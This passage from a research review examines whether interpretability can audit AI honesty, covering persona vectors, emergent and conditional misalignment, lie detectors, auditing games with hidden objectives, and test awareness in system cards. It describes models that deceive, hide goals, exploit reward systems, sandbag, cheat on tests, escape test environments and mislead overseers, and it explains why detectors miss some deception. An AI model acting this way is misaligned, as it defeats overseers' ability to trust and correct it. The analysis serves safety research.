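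*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides the evil text that models produce into harm as a means to an end, harm in response to an insult, harm for a moral ideal, and harm for pleasure. The vector for evil kept changing as a model trained, and vectors from different stages brought out noticeably different versions of the evil character. So "the evil vector" is an incomplete name unless it specifies the version of the model, as one would expect from the third view.

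A vector for a general role can also change a trait it was not built to change. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge. In a Gemma model, the best role vector reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made from examples of sycophancy. In a Qwen model, the figure was 98%. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the sycophancy vector, so reducing sycophancy is weak evidence that a vector represents it. The vectors could still work by the same mechanism, as the paper acknowledges. A sceptic agrees less with users for reasons that also affect other behaviour, and the paper did not test whether the steered models kept their general abilities.

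To distinguish a concept from a character, researchers could measure traits that usually go together but don't have to, such as honesty and kindness. A villain may be truthful, and a kind person may lie to spare someone's feelings. If a direction for dishonesty makes both characters lie more without changing how kind they are, it is a good candidate for a concept. If it also makes the kind person cruel, it is more likely to represent a character or a mixture of traits.

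Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers when it plays other characters. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, the change would be a shift towards a bad character rather than a general collapse.

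### Can the change be removed from the weights?

The interventions that work best on emergent misalignment act on activations or take place during training. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and none removed the misalignment. One deleted the part of the weight change that lay in the persona subspace. This part was only 0.3% of the total change, and deleting it had little more effect than deleting a random part of the same size.

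In another experiment, he edited the weights so that certain layers could no longer write to the persona subspace, then steered the model with gradually increasing strength until the misalignment returned. This took the same strength as in the unedited model. About 97% of the direction that carried the misalignment was again inside the subspace he had tried to clear. A test of the edited model's ordinary answers might not have revealed this.

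The disposition may still be editable despite these failures. All three edits translated directions in the activations into directions in the weights in the same way, and the resulting directions overlapped with the direction for misalignment hardly more than expected by chance. As with facts, knowing where a model represents something in its activations did not reveal which weights to change. Nadaf identified another set of weight directions in which the harmful training was concentrated, but he did not try editing those after training.

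Restricting these directions during training reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than restricting random directions did, although the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The restriction also greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a capable villain on request, lowering its score for this from 9.31 to 3.50.

Removing the persona subspace from the activations during fine-tuning also kept the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice. Nadaf measured this with the same ratings he used for misalignment, so the two results aren't independent. Casademunt and colleagues reported in 2025 that ablating selected directions during fine-tuning cut emergent misalignment tenfold while preserving performance on the narrow task, so whether the model still learns the task may depend on which directions one removes.

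The way a direction is suppressed also matters. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a smaller model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning instead of projecting it out, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They think the steering pushed the model too far in the opposite direction and training compensated. They ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

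*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment instead of removing it, so that it appears only in certain contexts. One of its experiments mixes the insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, then tests the model on ordinary questions and on the same questions inside a template for a web application. A developer who tested only the ordinary questions could conclude that the model's character had changed, even if only the contexts in which it misbehaves had changed.

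## What an audit of a concept can establish

Misbehaviour can persist in contexts that nobody tested, so auditors would like to check a model's honesty by examining its activations. Suppose they run a dishonesty detector on these activations throughout a long series of tests, and it never raises an alarm. If honesty is a separable feature and the detector reads it, the model was probably honest in those tests, and the same detector should also detect lies in other contexts. If honesty is an aspect of behaviour, the readings are only a sign that may help to predict what the model will do. If separability is relative, the result supports a claim about this version of the model on inputs like those in the tests.

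Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that it will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some dangerous models, because a model could pursue a goal without being aware enough of it to lie about it.

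### Which answers count as deceptive?

To measure a detector's reliability, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has suitable examples of strategic deception. They focus on this kind of deception because a strategic deceiver may work against ordinary tests. By contrast, developers can usually find and correct a habit such as flattery by watching the model's behaviour.

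A misleading act may have a simple cause. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. One way to tell these causes apart is to change what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. The model that denied the heater's recall may similarly have learned to deny faults whenever its instructions mention sales. Repeating the denial to a customer who is holding the recall notice would suggest a habit.

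Role-play is another obstacle. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks it whether some documents are safe after a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a passage of fiction that describes the agent's posture and steady voice and has the agent assure the President that all is well. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. When they asked several models whether they would expect such instructions in real use, most rated them much less plausible than instructions from real users. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have raised the suspicion.

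Instructions can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they struggled to make Gemini drop the claim, although it readily dropped the characters it played in MASK when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim was false but honest.

These obstacles have a common source. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so if we know two of them, we can often infer the third. We can work out what an animal believes from what it does because we know that it wants food and safety. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, and in a conversation its only actions are the statements whose honesty is in doubt. The problem remains even if we accept Dennett's account of belief, as Smith and colleagues do, because testing a disposition requires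 putting the model in other situations, which may change its beliefs.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but none sufficient. Researchers could look for knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, as *Telling FIBS* does. Knowing falsehoods are easier to produce, but labelling them still depends on what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a false sentence in a story should count.

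Researchers could also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. When a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is usually clear. But then every deceptive example contains explicit deceptive reasoning, and a detector may learn to recognise only that. Researchers could not use these examples to test whether the detector also catches a model that deceives without writing down its plan, which more capable models may be able to do.

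Researchers can also train a model to have a secret, but training it to say something doesn't guarantee that it believes the opposite. They still have to check its beliefs as they would for any other model, and this check gets harder the better the model hides the secret. Smith and colleagues think the most promising secrets are those that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

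Deception in realistic work may be easier to interpret, because an agent that edits files or runs programs can be caught doing something that contradicts its report. Smith and colleagues warned that such cases also allow more innocent explanations, and that models at the time might not deceive strategically in them at all. *Telling FIBS* reports that autonomous agents have since escaped their test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. These incidents may provide better examples, but researchers would still need to investigate why the agent acted as it did in each case.

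Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that nobody can show it without examples of strategic lies, and that a company would want evidence before pausing a deployment because of a detector's alarm. Their argument counts heavily against the strong hope but much less against the weak one, since an auditor can follow up an alarm without knowing whether the model's deception was strategic.

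### Could training make a detector unnecessary?

Developers might try to avoid the problem by rewarding models for honest answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on this approach. Latent knowledge here means what a model knows about facts its developers can't observe.

Suppose a model has to say whether programs are correct, and an engineer rewards the answers that she thinks are right. Let $Y$ be whether a program is correct, $o_A$ what the model observes and $o_E$ what the engineer observes. An honest model reports what it considers most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" reports what the engineer would conclude:

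$$d_{\text{honest}}=\arg\max_y P_A(Y=y\mid o_A),\qquad d_{\text{sim}}=\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid o_E).$$

$P_A$ stands for the model's own beliefs and $P$ for the true probabilities. The argument rests on the generous assumption that the engineer knows $P$. If the model and the engineer are both right about every program used in training, the two kinds of model give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only later, on a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

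Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model becomes an evaluation simulator, because simulating her earns more reward than honesty. They also prove that if she makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or an evaluation simulator, provided that training does not favour one equally capable model over another.

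The proofs assume that a capable model chooses the best policy under every possible change in its environment. They also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the model is never wrong about what it observes, and that every question is about the value of one variable. These assumptions mostly make honesty easier to define, so dropping them wouldn't obviously help developers.

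The assumption that training has no preference is easier to question. Real training favours some solutions over others, as it apparently favoured general misalignment over narrow misalignment. It might favour honesty, but nobody has shown this, and the theorem gives no probability for either outcome. The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that honest models are impossible or even unlikely.

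The result also does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability could provide feedback on a model's beliefs. To validate such a method, researchers would need cases where the honest answer and the engineer's answer differ. They could create some by planting flaws in programs without telling the engineer, but they would still have to assume that the method works on flaws nobody knows about. Behavioural audits face the same difficulty, since an honest model and one that simulates the auditors will give the same answer to any question the auditors can answer correctly.

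### Detectors tested on models with secrets

Cooney and colleagues tried to build models whose lies they could verify. They point out that such verification is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that another method can already expose. Cooney and colleagues also examined seven families of earlier models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

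Researchers trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and used the models' chain of thought to verify their planted beliefs. One model believed the user was female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was a woman and used the feminine form of the verb, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. On new tasks where gender was relevant, the two versions used their planted belief in 60% and 78% of cases, which suggests they had learned more than a set of denials.

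Cooney and colleagues compared how detectors performed on these models and on models that had only been instructed to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both this measure and the AUC.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained secrets |
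|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| a probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| a classifier of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With an AUC of 0.75, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold that researchers had set on ordinary text was in the wrong place. This matters in practice because an auditor has to choose a threshold before knowing which answers are lies. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the probe's original code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

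A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained secrets, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples where the belief was visible in it. They concluded that the strong hope was far from being met. Within a few months, *Telling FIBS* reported much better results with probes in the same setting, which shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

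### Auditing games

An auditor usually doesn't know which lie to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, attacks that provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because the successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, the experiment doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

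In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

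The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the audited model, and 58.0% of the time with its best tool. With that tool, another model wrote many varied text openings and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format, so the tool did not require access to the model's internals.

Tools that used the model's internals helped the agent on some versions of the model but not on others. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders helped it find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 using chat alone, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that didn't use internals. In another case, the autoencoder showed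 features for programming contests in a model that secretly cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

Steering for honesty did worst, lowering the success rate to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. The vector apparently made the models more likely to confess without making them more accurate about themselves. An auditor who judged the steering by the number of confessions would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

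These results come from a particular agent using particular tools, and a better agent might use the same features well. They also concern behaviours that chatting with a model can bring out. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which querying the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

### What alarms and silence are worth

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of responses that are deceptive, $r$ the detector's recall (the share of deceptive responses it flags) and $f$ its false positive rate (the share of honest responses it flags). The probability that an alarm is right is

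$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and the detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Of 100,000 responses, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest responses. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged responses, or about 9%, are therefore deceptive. Perfect recall would barely change that share, but lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about half.

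A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged responses. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 90% of the responses flagged by both would be deceptive. But if both detectors flag fiction as deception, their errors are not independent, and the second check helps much less.

The detector seems more reliable when it doesn't flag a response. It misses only five of the 100 deceptive responses, so the chance that an unflagged response is deceptive is about 1 in 20,000. But this figure depends on the 95% recall, which researchers measured on the kinds of deception they had examples of. Suppose the model has a second representation of deception that the detector can't read, and half of its deceptive responses use it. The detector flags only 1% of those, the same rate as for honest responses. It would then miss 52 of the 100, and the chance that an unflagged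 response is deceptive would be about 1 in 1,900. The original test would not have revealed these extra misses.

Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. If the detector missed lies at random, two unflagged denials of a hidden goal would be much better evidence than one. But if it can't detect the representation behind the denials, it will probably miss all of them. Retraining the model whenever the detector raises an alarm could make matters worse by removing only the deception that the detector can catch.

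### Internal features in system cards

Developers describe their safety tests in documents called system cards. The tests in Anthropic's cards make extensive use of internal features, partly to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments that use steering to inhibit the model's representations of being evaluated, both in scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaviour and in longer audits. If the model's good conduct depends on recognising the test, it should behave worse when these representations are inhibited.

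Later cards extended these methods. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored features while investigating cases of deception by omission, and reported an "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". The same confusion makes examples hard to label. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiments in tests of deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology, and estimated how often the model suspected it was being tested without saying so.

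The card for Claude Mythos Preview reports wider use of sparse autoencoders. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, the features included "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that used features for deception and awareness of testing to monitor samples of the model's training. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, judging by its activations, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The accuracy of this figure depends on whether the features represent what their labels describe. A feature that responded to contrived stories would give similar readings even if the model had drawn no conclusion about being tested.

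In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". Such a claim is reassuring only if the experiments behind it suppressed the awareness. If a model behaves just as well when steered to suppress it, the model may not need to recognise a test to behave well, or it may still recognise the test through a representation that the steering missed. If it behaves worse, the steering may have damaged something else. Steering with random vectors of the same strength would help rule this out.

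Evidence from behaviour has also changed Anthropic's overall risk assessment. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It kept the estimate at "low" when it released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the newer Mythos 5.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but complains that borderline judgements about risk categories come down to "vibes".

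### What each view recommends

Someone who thinks honesty is a separable feature should put most effort into finding that feature and checking that it passes the uniqueness test and responds to kinds of deception not used to find it. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector can work on new cases only if there is some consistent mechanism for it to detect. They expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms, so even this approach may yield several detectors instead of one.

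If honesty is an aspect of behaviour, auditors should mainly test behaviour broadly, in long tasks and unfamiliar contexts, with and without signs that the model is being tested. Internal readings would still help them decide where to look and predict what the model might do next. Barez and colleagues likewise treat internal and behavioural evidence as complementary, and list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of interpretability.

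If separability is relative, an audit should state the scope of each measurement. For example, it could report that a probe at the twentieth layer of one version of a model flagged 95% of lies about products and 1% of honest answers, at a threshold fixed beforehand. It should add that nobody tested the probe on misleading truths or hidden goals, and that any further training of the model would require a new test.
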